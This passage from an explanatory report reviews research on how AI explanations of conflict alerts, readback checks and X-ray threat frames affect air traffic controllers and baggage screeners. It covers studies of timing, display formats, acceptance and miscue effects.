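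New scanners may shorten the process further. Bates (2026), in *Tunnel vision*, reports that a Nuctech scanner at Shenzhen airport takes CT images of whole cargo containers without anyone unpacking them. It reportedly cut the security processing of a Boeing 747 freighter from an average of four hours to an hour and ten minutes. The article relies largely on the manufacturer. The figure also covers routine screening of the whole load, so it doesn't show how long one suspicious carton would wait.

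### Referrals before loading

Authorities can also stop a shipment because of its data, before anyone has seen an X-ray image. In advance cargo screening, the carrier or another company in the supply chain sends details of the shipment to the government, which assesses the risk before the cargo is loaded. The assessment can lead to three kinds of message besides clearance:

- A request for information, also called a referral for information, asks for missing or better data.
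- A request for screening requires a security check of the cargo.
- A do-not-load message tells the carrier to keep the cargo off the aircraft.

According to IATA, the United Kingdom introduced its PreDICT programme in stages. Companies first sent their data and received either error messages or confirmation that the assessment was complete. Requests for information and screening came in the third stage, and do-not-load messages in the fourth.

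The message gives the carrier an instruction and, indirectly, a rough reason. A request for information implies that officials can't assess the shipment from the data they have. A request for screening implies that they see enough risk to want a check, and a do-not-load message implies that they fear an immediate danger. None of these messages identifies the detail that caused concern, such as an unfamiliar sender or an odd combination of weight and contents.

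A sensible reason to withhold that detail is that explaining the targeting rules would also help smugglers. A US rule published in the Federal Register (2025) includes a section on exempting the advance cargo data from disclosure.

A carrier has less use for the reason than a screener does, since it has no alarm to judge. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2018) makes the company that files the data responsible for the data's accuracy, resolving referrals and dealing with do-not-load instructions. The company can't ignore a referral or an instruction on the grounds that p is too low.

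An explanation can still shorten the delay. Suppose a shipment's description says only "parts". If officials ask what kind of parts, the carrier can get the answer from the shipper in one call. If they ask only for better data, its staff might also check the address, the weight and the recipient. This kind of explanation reveals little about how officials choose their targets. In a screening request, it would help to name the type of check required, and perhaps the package to start with, even if the reason for suspicion stays secret.

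Asking for information is also a quick form of investigation that officials can try before a slower one. A good answer may lower p enough to make a search unnecessary, though someone who has hidden a bomb can also give a plausible description.

### How long people spend on an explanation

How long an explanation takes to read depends partly on its format. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues measured this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) with 283 online participants, none of whom were controllers or screeners. Each participant predicted whether each of 15 university students would drop out, based on data such as grades and tuition debts. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

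One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which data had influenced it most, with the same information shown as coloured highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as text. The researchers estimated how each format changed the time between seeing the suggestion and making the final choice.

| Format | Time compared with no explanation | Approximate time from a four-second baseline |
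|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 7.5 seconds |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 13 seconds |
| Text | 4.0 times | 16 seconds |

The four seconds are the baseline in the researchers' statistical model, so the last column is only a guide to the scale. The times also include the time spent thinking about the decision. A controller who knows a display well would probably be faster, but one watching 15 other aircraft might not be.

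Highlighting had an advantage because participants already knew the table and only had to notice which parts had changed colour. With the bar chart, they first had to find the items they cared about. A label next to the aircraft on the radar screen, or a mark on the X-ray image, should have the same advantage.

People spend less time on an explanation when they think they don't need it. In one study, participants took 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it didn't. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. That round used the easiest case in the set, and the AI agreed with every participant. Most had evidently not read the explanation closely, but they still did reasonably well on the task.

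Spillner and colleagues found no sign that extra time led to better answers. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds. People may have spent longer on harder cases, so this doesn't prove that taking longer made their answers worse. Still, a designer shouldn't treat a long reading time as evidence of careful checking. The slower formats were also more persuasive, sometimes when the AI was wrong, and this leads to over-reliance.

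Workload also affects how people handle alerts. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) had 30 people control simulated drones while doing several tasks at once, one of them with AI help. As the workload grew, participants checked fewer of the AI's alerts, even though many of these were false. How often they used the explanations depended significantly on task priority but not on workload. A designer who assumes that everyone will read the explanation on every alert is likely to overestimate both the time explanations take and their benefit.

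### Two aircraft closing at 16 miles a minute

Suppose two airliners are flying head-on at the same altitude, each at 480 knots (nautical miles an hour), so the distance between them shrinks by 16 miles a minute. If an alert goes off two minutes before they would meet, they are 32 miles apart and will come within the 5-mile minimum in about 101 seconds. If the controller spends 15 seconds reading a text explanation, the planes get 4 miles closer in that time.

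That leaves 86 seconds, but it assumes a two-minute warning, which is about the most that short-term conflict alert offers. In EUROCONTROL's 2017 guidelines, the warning time runs to the predicted hazardous situation, not to a collision. If that situation is the loss of 5-mile separation, a full two-minute warning would begin with the aircraft 37 miles apart. According to the guidelines, sudden manoeuvres may also leave too little time.

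The settings recommended in EUROCONTROL's 2009 technical guidance give a shorter warning, 50 to 90 seconds for en-route traffic. They also set the alert distance below the 5-mile legal minimum, typically between 2.5 and 4.5 miles, because a 5-mile setting would produce too many nuisance alerts. With a 4-mile setting, the two airliners would be 5 miles apart nearly four seconds before they were 4 miles apart, so the controller would have about 46 to 86 seconds before separation was lost.

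The same guidance suggests allowing 50 to 70 seconds for the controller, the radio exchange, the pilot and the aircraft to react. That leaves 16 to 36 seconds to spare with the longest recommended warning and none with the shortest. The aircraft also need time to move apart after they begin to turn. Fifteen seconds of extra reading would fit only in the cases with more time to spare.

Some of the reaction time is the controller's own assessment, though, and a good explanation could replace part of that. If a label shows at once which aircraft is at the wrong altitude, the controller doesn't have to compare the radar display with the clearances. The net delay from an explanation is the time it takes to read minus the checking time it saves, so a few well-placed words could make the controller's response faster overall.

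Real alerts can leave little time to act. *PASS Final report* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010) analysed 180 European incidents in which a conflict alert or the aircraft's own collision avoidance system went off. In en-route airspace, the conflict alert came on average 26 seconds before the aircraft lost separation. Controllers gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert, and the aircraft usually began to respond about 10 seconds later.

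Subtracting one average from another suggests, roughly, that the first aircraft began to manoeuvre about six seconds before separation was lost. Another 15 seconds of reading would have delayed the manoeuvre until nine seconds after the loss. Aircraft that lose separation don't necessarily collide, and onboard collision avoidance systems provide a further defence, but two airliners closing at 16 miles a minute cover their last 5 miles in under 19 seconds.

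These incidents were more serious than usual because the researchers relied heavily on reported events. Ordinary alerts may well leave more time. But controllers most need an explanation when they have misunderstood a dangerous situation, so designers should focus on those cases.

The earlier example of the airliner that climbs past its cleared altitude could be one of these. Software that uses the cleared altitude predicts that the crew will level off, so it gives no alert until they fail to. At a climb rate of 2,000 feet a minute, the airliner would then cover the remaining 1,000 feet to the other aircraft's altitude in 30 seconds. Software that ignores the clearance can warn earlier, but it also gives alerts for many crews who are about to level off correctly. EUROCONTROL says that using the cleared altitude can reduce alerts by up to 90%, but it recommends neither option and leaves air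 navigation providers to weigh the risks.

The software also takes time to confirm a conflict before alerting the controller. It usually waits until it has detected the conflict two or three times in four or five updates, so that a single erratic radar reading doesn't trigger an alert. EUROCONTROL warns that requiring four or five detections could delay an alert by up to 20 or 25 seconds if the system updates every four seconds. A 15-second explanation would delay the controller by a similar amount, after the software has already used some of the available time.

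The decision model shows when this might be worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all conflict alerts are true, and that an unnecessary manoeuvre counts as a harm of 1 and failing to prevent a dangerous encounter as a harm of 10,000. A controller who acts on every alert causes an average harm of 0.5 per alert through unnecessary manoeuvres. Even an explanation that exposed every false alert could prevent no more than that. If reading it made the controller too late for one in every 1,000 true alerts, it would add an average harm of 5 per alert. With these numbers, the controller should act first and find out later whether the alert was false.

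An explanation can be worth the delay if the controller might otherwise wrongly ignore the alert. Suppose controllers dismiss one true alert in 100, and explanations prevent half of these mistakes. Explanations would then prevent an average loss of 25 per alert, five times the loss from late reactions. Aveneau and colleagues found that controllers did not react to 14% of conflict alerts, but don't report how many of those alerts required a reaction. For an alert this urgent, the best use of an explanation is to quickly convince a doubtful controller that the danger is real.

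More warning would allow a longer explanation. If a planning tool found the same head-on conflict six minutes ahead, the aircraft would still be 96 miles apart, and the 4 miles they closed while the controller read would matter much less. The controller could also use the explanation to choose between several solutions. But the tool would be wrong more often, because either aircraft might turn or change altitude in the meantime. The controller would then have more reason to ask how the tool made its prediction.

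## Explaining conflict alerts and advice to air traffic controllers

When a controller has time for an explanation, it can cover why the system expects a conflict, why it proposes a particular manoeuvre, or both. The system can be wrong about either the conflict or the manoeuvre. For example, it may correctly predict that two aircraft will come too close, but propose a turn that would send one of them into a thunderstorm.

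AI engineers often explain a decision with a chart of the data that influenced it most. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, tried this with a neural network that steers one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The network estimates Q, the future reward that each possible turn would bring, and the aircraft makes the turn with the highest Q. The chart shows how much that highest value would change if one input changed slightly:

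importance of an input = |∂Q<sub>max</sub> / ∂(input)|

When the aircraft is close to the no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates have the tallest bars. This helps an engineer check that the network responds to sensible data. It would help a controller much less, because a map already shows that the aircraft is close to the zone, and the bars don't show why the aircraft should turn left rather than right. Mehmeti and colleagues did not test the chart with controllers. The projects that tested explanations with controllers mostly drew the explanations on the radar picture, in terms of aircraft, routes and distances.

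### Marking the aircraft behind a decision

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the British air navigation provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It builds software agents that control simulated traffic and might one day suggest clearances to controllers. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents at work.

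The display marks one aircraft as the subject and draws coloured circles around the "relevant aircraft", the traffic that limits what the subject can safely and efficiently do. A list in the corner shows the agent's latest clearances. The researchers chose this design after talking to controllers, who reason about traffic in the same way.

The circles mean something different for each agent. Hawk follows rules, and its display circles any aircraft that might lose separation with the subject. It doesn't plan beyond the next clearance, so it has no plan to draw, and controllers have to infer what it will do from the list. Falcon is an optimiser. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for the most efficient route and identifies the traffic in the way. It adds the traffic that affects those aircraft, and so on, before it optimises all their plans together and draws them on the screen.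 If aircraft A conflicts with B, and B with C, Falcon's display can circle C as relevant to A even though A and C never come near each other.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which covers the project's simulated airspace, therefore requires a separate check of the circles for each agent. Experts can judge whether they would have picked the same aircraft, which is a good test of whether the explanation makes sense to a controller. Developers also need to confirm from the agent's records that those aircraft affected the decision, because an agent could make a bad decision for a bad reason while its display circled all the right aircraft.

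In the think-aloud sessions, the circles helped controllers find a fault in Hawk. It had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one controller described as "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft gains one mile every five minutes, so if it started 10 miles behind, it would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum. By then, one of them might well have left the sector. Without the circle, the controllers could have noticed that Hawk was overcautious, but they couldn't have seen which aircraft had caused it.

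The circles were less helpful when Hawk didn't give an instruction that controllers expected. It kept giving headings to a flight that could have gone back to its own route, and the controllers couldn't work out why. Marking the traffic that led to one instruction doesn't explain why another was never given. To explain that, the display would need to show which condition for releasing the aircraft hadn't been met, or that Hawk had no rule for releasing it.

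Controllers liked having Falcon's complete plans but found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's. One said that Hawk showed immediately what was relevant, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". Falcon's plans depend on one another, so a controller can't properly judge one plan without looking at several others. Showing only the subject aircraft's plan would make the screen easier to read but could make a sensible turn look pointless. A reasonable compromise would be to show the plans for the subject aircraft and the aircraft directly in its way first, and the rest on request.

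The controllers often judged that the agents didn't control traffic well, and trusted them less after seeing the same mistake again. An explanation should lower trust in an agent that isn't very good. Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part, so the sessions are more useful for design ideas than as evidence of how often circles help.

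Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, records its reasons as it plans. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) designed it for airspace with fixed parallel lanes and describe it in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. When Mallard predicts a conflict, it tries strategies from a list that controllers helped to write, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes or having one climb while the other descends. It simulates each option with different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute radio failure before choosing one.

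Mallard links every instruction to the conflict it addresses, the strategy behind it and the condition for giving it, such as the aircraft being more than 5 miles apart. An explanation can come directly from this record, so nobody has to reconstruct the reason afterwards. However, Mallard relies on lanes to keep its choices simple, and it would have far more options to consider in most of today's airspace. Kent and colleagues have carried out only preliminary walkthroughs with controllers and tests in simplified scenarios.

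### Explaining a mistake in a pilot's readback

A misunderstanding on the radio can create danger before any tracks converge. Pilots read instructions back to the controller, who is supposed to notice and correct any errors. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, present a system that checks these readbacks and explains the errors in a short text.

SCOPE works from transcripts of the instruction and the reply. A small classifier first labels the readback as correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or something else. A language model then picks out details such as the heading, altitude and call sign in both messages and compares them. It can change the label before it writes the explanation. If there is an error, SCOPE also proposes a corrected readback.

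In one example, a controller told flight CCA 118 to turn right to heading 330, and the pilot read back "30". The classifier missed the error, but the language model detected it and attributed it to the pilot mishearing the heading. The pilot also gave the flight number as 1118, so a complete explanation would mention both errors. The stated cause is also a guess, because the pilot may have heard the heading correctly and misspoken, or the transcript may have lost a digit. Showing "330" and "30" side by side without giving a cause would be safer, since the controller has to correct the pilot in any case.

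Deng and colleagues tested SCOPE on 1,140 exchanges. It labelled 91.05% of them correctly when the language model was given four examples of each kind of readback. The language model's second check helped especially with incorrect readbacks, raising accuracy from about 72% to 91%. The researchers started with real radio traffic from China but created the faulty readbacks, which made up about 44% of the test exchanges, by altering correct ones. Real errors are much rarer, so most of SCOPE's alerts in a control centre could be false. The language model writes its explanation to fit its chosen label, so a false alert would also come with a reason.

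SCOPE also corrected 96.63% of the faulty readbacks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because once SCOPE has detected an error, it builds the correction just by moving the call sign to the end of the controller's own instruction. The controller also already knows what the instruction was.

Two other language models, GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Quality | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
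|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.66 | 4.81 |
| Completeness | 4.24 | 3.87 |
| Conciseness | 4.13 | 4.20 |

No controllers graded the explanations. Language models can probably judge quite well whether an explanation correctly identifies a wrong heading, but their scores for conciseness don't show whether a controller could read it between two radio calls. Deng and colleagues could test this by timing how quickly controllers correct the pilot when they see the full explanation and when they see only the two conflicting numbers.

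### Turning a search for solutions into a heat map

Once a system has detected a conflict, it may also propose a way out. ARTIMATION, one of the European projects, tested three ways of presenting such advice. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describe how its software finds a solution with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection:

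1. It creates many candidate solutions. Each is a set of flight paths for all the aircraft involved, some changed and some not.
2. It scores each candidate by how long any conflict lasts, how long the paths are and how many turns the controller would have to order.
3. It keeps mostly the best candidates, along with some worse ones so that the search doesn't narrow too early.
4. It changes some paths at random, combines parts of different candidates, and scores the results again.

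After many rounds, the software proposes the best solution it has found. The black-box display shows only this solution, including each aircraft's path, the turns in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. In one example, flight RYR448 turns twice and then rejoins its route, while the other aircraft flies straight on, and the two pass 7.2 miles apart. The display doesn't explain how the software found the solution, but a controller can still check whether it would work.

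The heat map also shows the paths that the software tried while searching for a solution. It blurs each path into a band and adds the bands together, so the colour is strongest where many paths overlap. Green marks route changes that keep the aircraft more than 7 miles apart, and red marks those that bring them closer than that. In an example with three aircraft, the map shows that one can continue straight or turn left, while the other two have to turn left. The point where green changes to red shows how long each turn can be delayed.

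The colours let a controller check whether another turn would work just as well, but they are easy to misread. Red can include legal paths, because the legal minimum separation is only 5 miles. A strong green means that the software tried many safe paths in that area, not that the safety margin is larger. A blank area may also be safe if the software never tried paths there. Each candidate solution is a complete set of paths for all the aircraft, so if a controller picks one path from each aircraft's green area, those paths may still conflict.

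The storyboard shows the solution as a series of pictures, one for each step. It can also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which shows what the controller would have to do if they didn't act immediately. The black-box display doesn't include this information, which a controller with other urgent work needs in order to judge how long the conflict can wait.

### Two accounts of the same 21 people

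ARTIMATION tested the displays with 11 experts and 10 students at the French civil aviation school ENAC. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who now worked in research or training. The students were about to leave for their first control centres.

The researchers prepared 10 scenarios from recorded traffic, with easy and hard conflicts. They made conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic, and three controllers checked the difficulty. In each scenario, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then saw one of the displays for up to 60 seconds, but could move on after 30. They then drew their own solution and answered questions. Sensors on their heads recorded brain activity.

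Hurter and colleagues published the first analysis in 2024. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from the same participants again but left out the storyboard. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether people wanted to use the heat map.

| | Hurter and colleagues | Cartocci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Black box, heat map, storyboard | Black box, heat map |
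| Scenarios analysed for each display | Two | One |
| Wanting to use the tool and liking its interface | Black box higher than heat map (p = 0.033) | Heat map higher than black box (p = 0.048) |
| Workload measured from brain activity | No comparison reported | Lower with the heat map (p = 0.034) |
| Acceptance measured from brain activity | No significant difference between displays | No significant difference (p = 0.070) |

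In the first analysis, the black box also scored higher than the storyboard for understanding, ease of use and acceptability. Its lead over the heat map came mainly from the experts' ratings. The students' acceptability ratings didn't differ significantly between displays, and neither did trust in the sample as a whole.

These tests covered all 21 people, but the average ratings in the 2024 paper's tables seem to come from only nine. Almost all the averages are multiples of one ninth, such as 4.56, which is 41 divided by 9. If 21 people each give a whole-number rating, their average can be 4.52 or 4.57 but not 4.56. The paper doesn't identify the nine. They may have been experts, because their ratings for future use match the paper's description of the experts' opinions, which were neutral for the black box and lower for the other displays. The statistical tables in the later article cover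 all 21.

Subject to that caution, the nine people found the solution easier to understand with the black box than with the heat map. The black box scored 4.56 out of 5 in easy scenarios and 3.89 in hard ones, while the heat map scored 3.67 and 3.11. The heat map also did not make it any clearer to them why the software proposed the solution. On that question, both displays scored 4.33 in easy scenarios and 3.44 in hard ones.

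The workload result is compatible with the questionnaires, because a participant's brain may have worked less hard with the heat map even if they disliked it. Cartocci and colleagues calculated workload as the strength of the theta brain rhythm at the front of the head divided by the strength of the alpha rhythm at the back. The choice of display accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in this measure, and about 90% came from unexplained differences between people. The article has no data on how quickly or accurately participants solved the conflicts, so the lower workload doesn't show that they made better decisions.

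The disagreement about willingness to use the tool is harder to resolve. Both papers combine the same two questions, about wanting to use the tool in future and liking its interface. Participants answered them once for each display, so analysing fewer scenarios should make no difference. Leaving out the storyboard could change the p-value, but not which of the other two displays had the higher average. Unless the researchers scored or selected the answers differently, which neither paper mentions, one paper must have the direction of the difference wrong. The project has deposited its data, so someone could check.

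Until then, the interviews are the best evidence. All 11 experts preferred the black box, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. Among the students, six chose the black box for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard. In total, 17 of the 21 people interviewed preferred the black box. The later article also reports that the experts favoured the black box, which is hard to reconcile with its questionnaire result.

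Participants who preferred the black box said it was clear, looked familiar and let them decide faster. They worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard would hold their attention for too long. Students who liked the heat map said it let them work out their own solution, for instance one that avoided bad weather the software didn't account for.

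Many participants thought AI advice was unnecessary for two aircraft but might help with three or more. This is a problem for the heat map, which fills with more coloured areas as conflicts become more complex. Several participants suggested using the richer displays for training, although two warned that students who start too early might copy the software before developing their own strategies.

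Some of the experts' objections were to the algorithm's solutions rather than the display. The experts sometimes change several flights slightly so that no single flight has a long detour, whereas the algorithm tended to change fewer flights. A heat map can show that another solution is possible, but it doesn't make the recommended one fairer to the flights involved. If controllers reject advice for this reason, the designer should change how the algorithm scores solutions before trying to explain them better.

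### When the advice matches the controller's own style

MAHALO, another European project, studied this kind of disagreement. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an early account of the project, distinguishes a "confusing" system, which does the right thing without showing why, from a "peculiar" one, which does something strange but shows why. An explanation could help with a confusing system, but a controller may fully understand a peculiar system's advice and still not want it.

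An earlier project, MUFASA, had secretly replayed controllers' own solutions to them as automated advice. Sixteen controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice and responded to it faster, but they sometimes rejected their own solutions when they believed a machine had produced them. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed up with 14 controllers to find out why.

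*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* describes a MAHALO project experiment for which Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers and analysed data from 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give the total as 35. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict.

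The advice came from three sources. Personal advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, group advice imitated those of the participants as a whole, and optimised advice ignored their habits and aimed for safe separation with little deviation from the route. The researchers combined each kind of advice with three displays:

- a line showing the proposed heading
- the line and a solution space diagram, which shows the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict
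- the line, the diagram and a short text that included the separation the advice aimed for

The solution space diagram relies on simple geometry. If two converging aircraft keep their present speeds and headings, the smallest distance between them will be

d = R × sin θ

where R is their distance now, and θ is the angle between the line joining them and the direction in which one is moving relative to the other. When they are 30 miles apart, θ has to be at least about 10 degrees for them to stay 5 miles apart. At 15 miles, it has to be about 20 degrees. The diagram colours the unsafe options red, so the controller can see which turns are still available without doing the calculation.

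The source of the advice clearly affected how the controllers responded, but they didn't always prefer advice in their own style. The table shows which advice they agreed with most.

| Country | Angle between the aircraft's tracks | Advice with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68° | Optimised, ahead of personal and group |
| Italy | 134° | No overall difference |
| Sweden | 68° | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
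| Sweden | 134° | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

One reason for the mixed results is that the optimised advice differed between the countries. In Italy, it came early and aimed for a separation of roughly 7 miles. In Sweden, it came later than most personal advice and aimed for about 10.5 miles, which many controllers considered excessive. The personal advice also reflected each controller's own way of solving conflicts imperfectly. Westin and colleagues had only six solutions from each controller for each conflict, too few to train a reliable model, so they looked for consistent patterns and built the personal advice from those. Most controllers hadn't been very consistent in which aircraft they turned, in which direction or by how much.

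The amount of explanation made no significant difference when Westin and colleagues averaged over all three sources of advice. They had expected fuller displays to make controllers more positive, but the trend was in the opposite direction. In the Italian scenario with the 134-degree angle, agreement with group advice rose as the display became fuller, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell.

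The likely explanation is that the fuller displays showed controllers how far apart the software's advice would keep the aircraft, so they could compare that distance with the margin they preferred. In the same Italian scenario, with the fullest display, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised advice typically left the planned separation unchanged, while those with a different preference typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. Each group had only nine people, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so the general pattern matters more than the exact figures.

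An explanation can therefore succeed even when it lowers acceptance. If the text shows that the software is aiming for 10.5 miles, a controller who knows that 7 is enough can sensibly change the heading. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help people judge whether a solution suits the situation, even if they end up disagreeing with it.

Explanations also had little opportunity to help in MAHALO, because every conflict involved two aircraft at the same altitude. ARTIMATION's participants felt they could solve conflicts of this kind without AI, and an experienced controller can probably see without a diagram why one aircraft should turn. Complex conflicts between four or five aircraft would be a fairer test of explanations.

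### A table of conflicts and solutions

Valle, Lema and colleagues describe software from the TAPAS project in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. The software projects flights 10 minutes ahead and shows a table of every conflict it finds. Each entry includes the aircraft, their altitudes, the time until the conflict and a red bar for severity, which combines how far inside the separation minimum the aircraft will come with how fast they are closing. A second table ranks possible clearances by how likely they are to resolve the conflict.

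Spanish controllers used this system in a three-day simulation of two sectors above Madrid. They understood the table quickly, but said they would need only a few of its columns:

- the flights involved
- the time until the conflict
- the predicted separation at the closest point
- the best solution
- where or when the aircraft should return to its planned route

The controllers wanted one solution by default, with the option to look for more. A separate three-dimensional picture of the conflict added nothing useful to what the radar display already showed. The table worked better after the researchers moved it from a second screen onto the radar display, because the controllers no longer had to look away from the traffic.

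The last item on their list is easy for a designer to overlook. A controller advised to turn an aircraft 20 degrees left also needs to know when it can turn back, and an explanation of why the software chose left doesn't include that information. This kind of problem also puzzled the controllers watching Hawk.

Most of the controllers said that more explanation wouldn't have improved their understanding of live conflicts. They tended to accept solutions that worked, even when they would have chosen differently, and their trust depended more on how well the system performed than on its explanations. Explanations were more welcome in training, but people rarely consulted them once they understood how the system worked.

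### Choosing what to draw

None of these projects compared all the main forms of explanation with the same controllers, so it isn't possible to rank the forms, though each suits a different question.

| Form | Question it can answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted aircraft | Which traffic caused this alert or advice? | Doesn't show how serious the danger is |
| Solution diagram | Which headings and speeds are still safe? | Takes practice to read, and doesn't show why the software prefers one safe option |
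| Heat map | What other routes did the software try? | Can hide traffic, and the colours are easy to misread |
| Storyboard | What happens at each step, and how long can it wait? | Takes too much attention during live work |
| Short text | Which number is wrong, or how close will the aircraft come? | The controller has to match it to the right aircraft |

For a conflict that needs attention now, highlighting the aircraft is the best starting point, because the controller has to find them anyway and the mark takes up little space. But the mark needs a number beside it. Hawk's circle alone could make one aircraft gaining on another at 12 knots look as urgent as a head-on conflict, whereas "5 miles apart in 25 minutes" would show at once that the conflict can wait.

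If the system also gives advice, the display should add the proposed path, the smallest predicted separation, and the point where the aircraft returns to its route. Such a display resembles ARTIMATION's black-box display, and controllers in the TAPAS simulation asked for much the same information.

A solution diagram or heat map is more useful when the controller wants to change the advice. Suppose the software proposes a left turn and the pilot reports a storm on that side. The controller needs to know whether a right turn is safe, which a list of reasons for turning left doesn't show. A solution diagram can show this from the aircraft's current positions and speeds. A heat map can show it only if the software's search included right turns, so the display should distinguish routes that failed from those the software never tried. Showing the map for one aircraft at a time would keep the rest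 of the traffic visible.

The storyboard belongs mainly in training and debriefing, where people have time to work through a solution step by step. But its limit solution should also appear on the live display. With a short label such as "turn within 90 seconds", a busy controller could decide whether to deal with the conflict first or answer the pilot who is already calling.

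## Explaining threat alarms in X-ray images to security screeners

For a screener, the simplest explanation of an alarm is the red frame around the suspicious part of the X-ray image.

### What a frame is worth to a professional

A frame on an X-ray image shows the screener where to look, which helps most when the screener would not otherwise have looked there. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had no screening experience. Both groups searched X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group could use a simulated detector that framed either the whole bag or the suspected item.

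The students' average d′, the measure of detection ability introduced earlier, was 1.49 with the detector and 1.15 without it. The screeners averaged 2.33 with it and 2.29 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Each group had only 15 people, so the study may have missed a small benefit, and professionals find guns and knives fairly easy to detect. Still, results from lay participants alone may overstate how much a frame helps screeners.

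### When the frame marks the wrong object

A frame can also draw attention away from a real threat. To measure this, Huegli and colleagues recruited 112 professional cabin baggage screeners at an international airport. They analysed the results of 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who didn't finish.

Each screener had 15 seconds to judge each of 534 colour images, every one showing a bag from two angles. Of the bags, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated detector looked only for explosives. It drew a frame around 48 of the 64 bombs (a hit rate of 75%) and drew 32 wrong frames on the other images (a false alarm rate of 7%). The researchers divided the screeners into three groups, which differed only in where the wrong frames appeared.

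| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on bags with a gun | Wrong frames on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both kinds of error | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The instructions warned screeners about miscues, and the screeners practised on 66 images with feedback. Even so, the knife detection rate was about 8 percentage points lower among those who saw miscues than among those who saw only false alarms. The difference was statistically significant for both the miscue group (p = 0.04) and the mixed group (p = 0.02). Miscues had less effect on gun detection, as guns are larger and easier to recognise.

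The average may understate the harm because it covers all the knives, and only half of them had a misplaced frame in the miscue group and only a quarter in the mixed group. If the whole loss occurred on those images, it would be about 16 points in the miscue group and 32 in the mixed group. The second figure is surprisingly large, but the mixed group also found fewer guns than the false-alarm group, so its members may have been slightly weaker screeners to begin with.

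For bombs, however, the three groups did not differ significantly, finding between 90% and 93% of them. The detector had framed only 75%, so the screeners must have found most of the others themselves. A frame around a real bomb helps even if the detector often makes mistakes elsewhere, provided the screener can recognise the bomb.

### Why a frame can end the search too early

Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may cause screeners to stop searching. In the earlier example of the cheese and the knife, recognising the cheese feels like the end of the task because it explains the alarm, but the screener must still decide whether the whole bag is safe.

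Earlier research makes this plausible. People who have dealt with one suspicious object often miss a second, especially if the two look different, as a framed block and a thin blade do.

The experiment doesn't prove this. Stopping early should save time, but response times did not differ significantly between the groups. The effect might have been too small to show up in the typical response time across all bags with guns or knives. Or screeners may have kept looking but searched less well after the interruption. Huegli and colleagues suggest recording eye movements, which could show whether screeners ever looked at the knife.

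Experience at a checkpoint could make the problem worse. In the miscue group, every bag with a wrong frame contained a gun or knife, so a screener who recognised the cheese had good reason to keep searching. At an airport, nearly all wrong frames appear on harmless bags. Screeners can easily learn to treat a false alarm as a sign that the bag is safe, and could then miss a weapon in the rare bag that has both.

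One remedy might be to remove the frame once the screener dismisses it and show the words "check the rest of the bag". That would be easy to test with the same images.

### Sending every alarmed bag to a search

Huegli and colleagues instead recommend changing the procedure so that every explosives alarm leads to an automated decision. The first screener would still inspect the image, because detectors miss some bombs and don't detect knives.

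Stronger evidence for this rule comes from an experiment in which screeners could not easily check the frame. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) hid bombs, guns and knives inside laptops and other electronic devices and analysed results from 98 professional screeners. One group saw the devices in trays without help from a detector, the second saw them in trays with the detector's frames, and the third saw them inside packed bags with the frames. The detector again framed 75% of the bombs.

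| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Real bomb alarms the screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms they dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Bombs without a frame that they missed | 60% | 82% |

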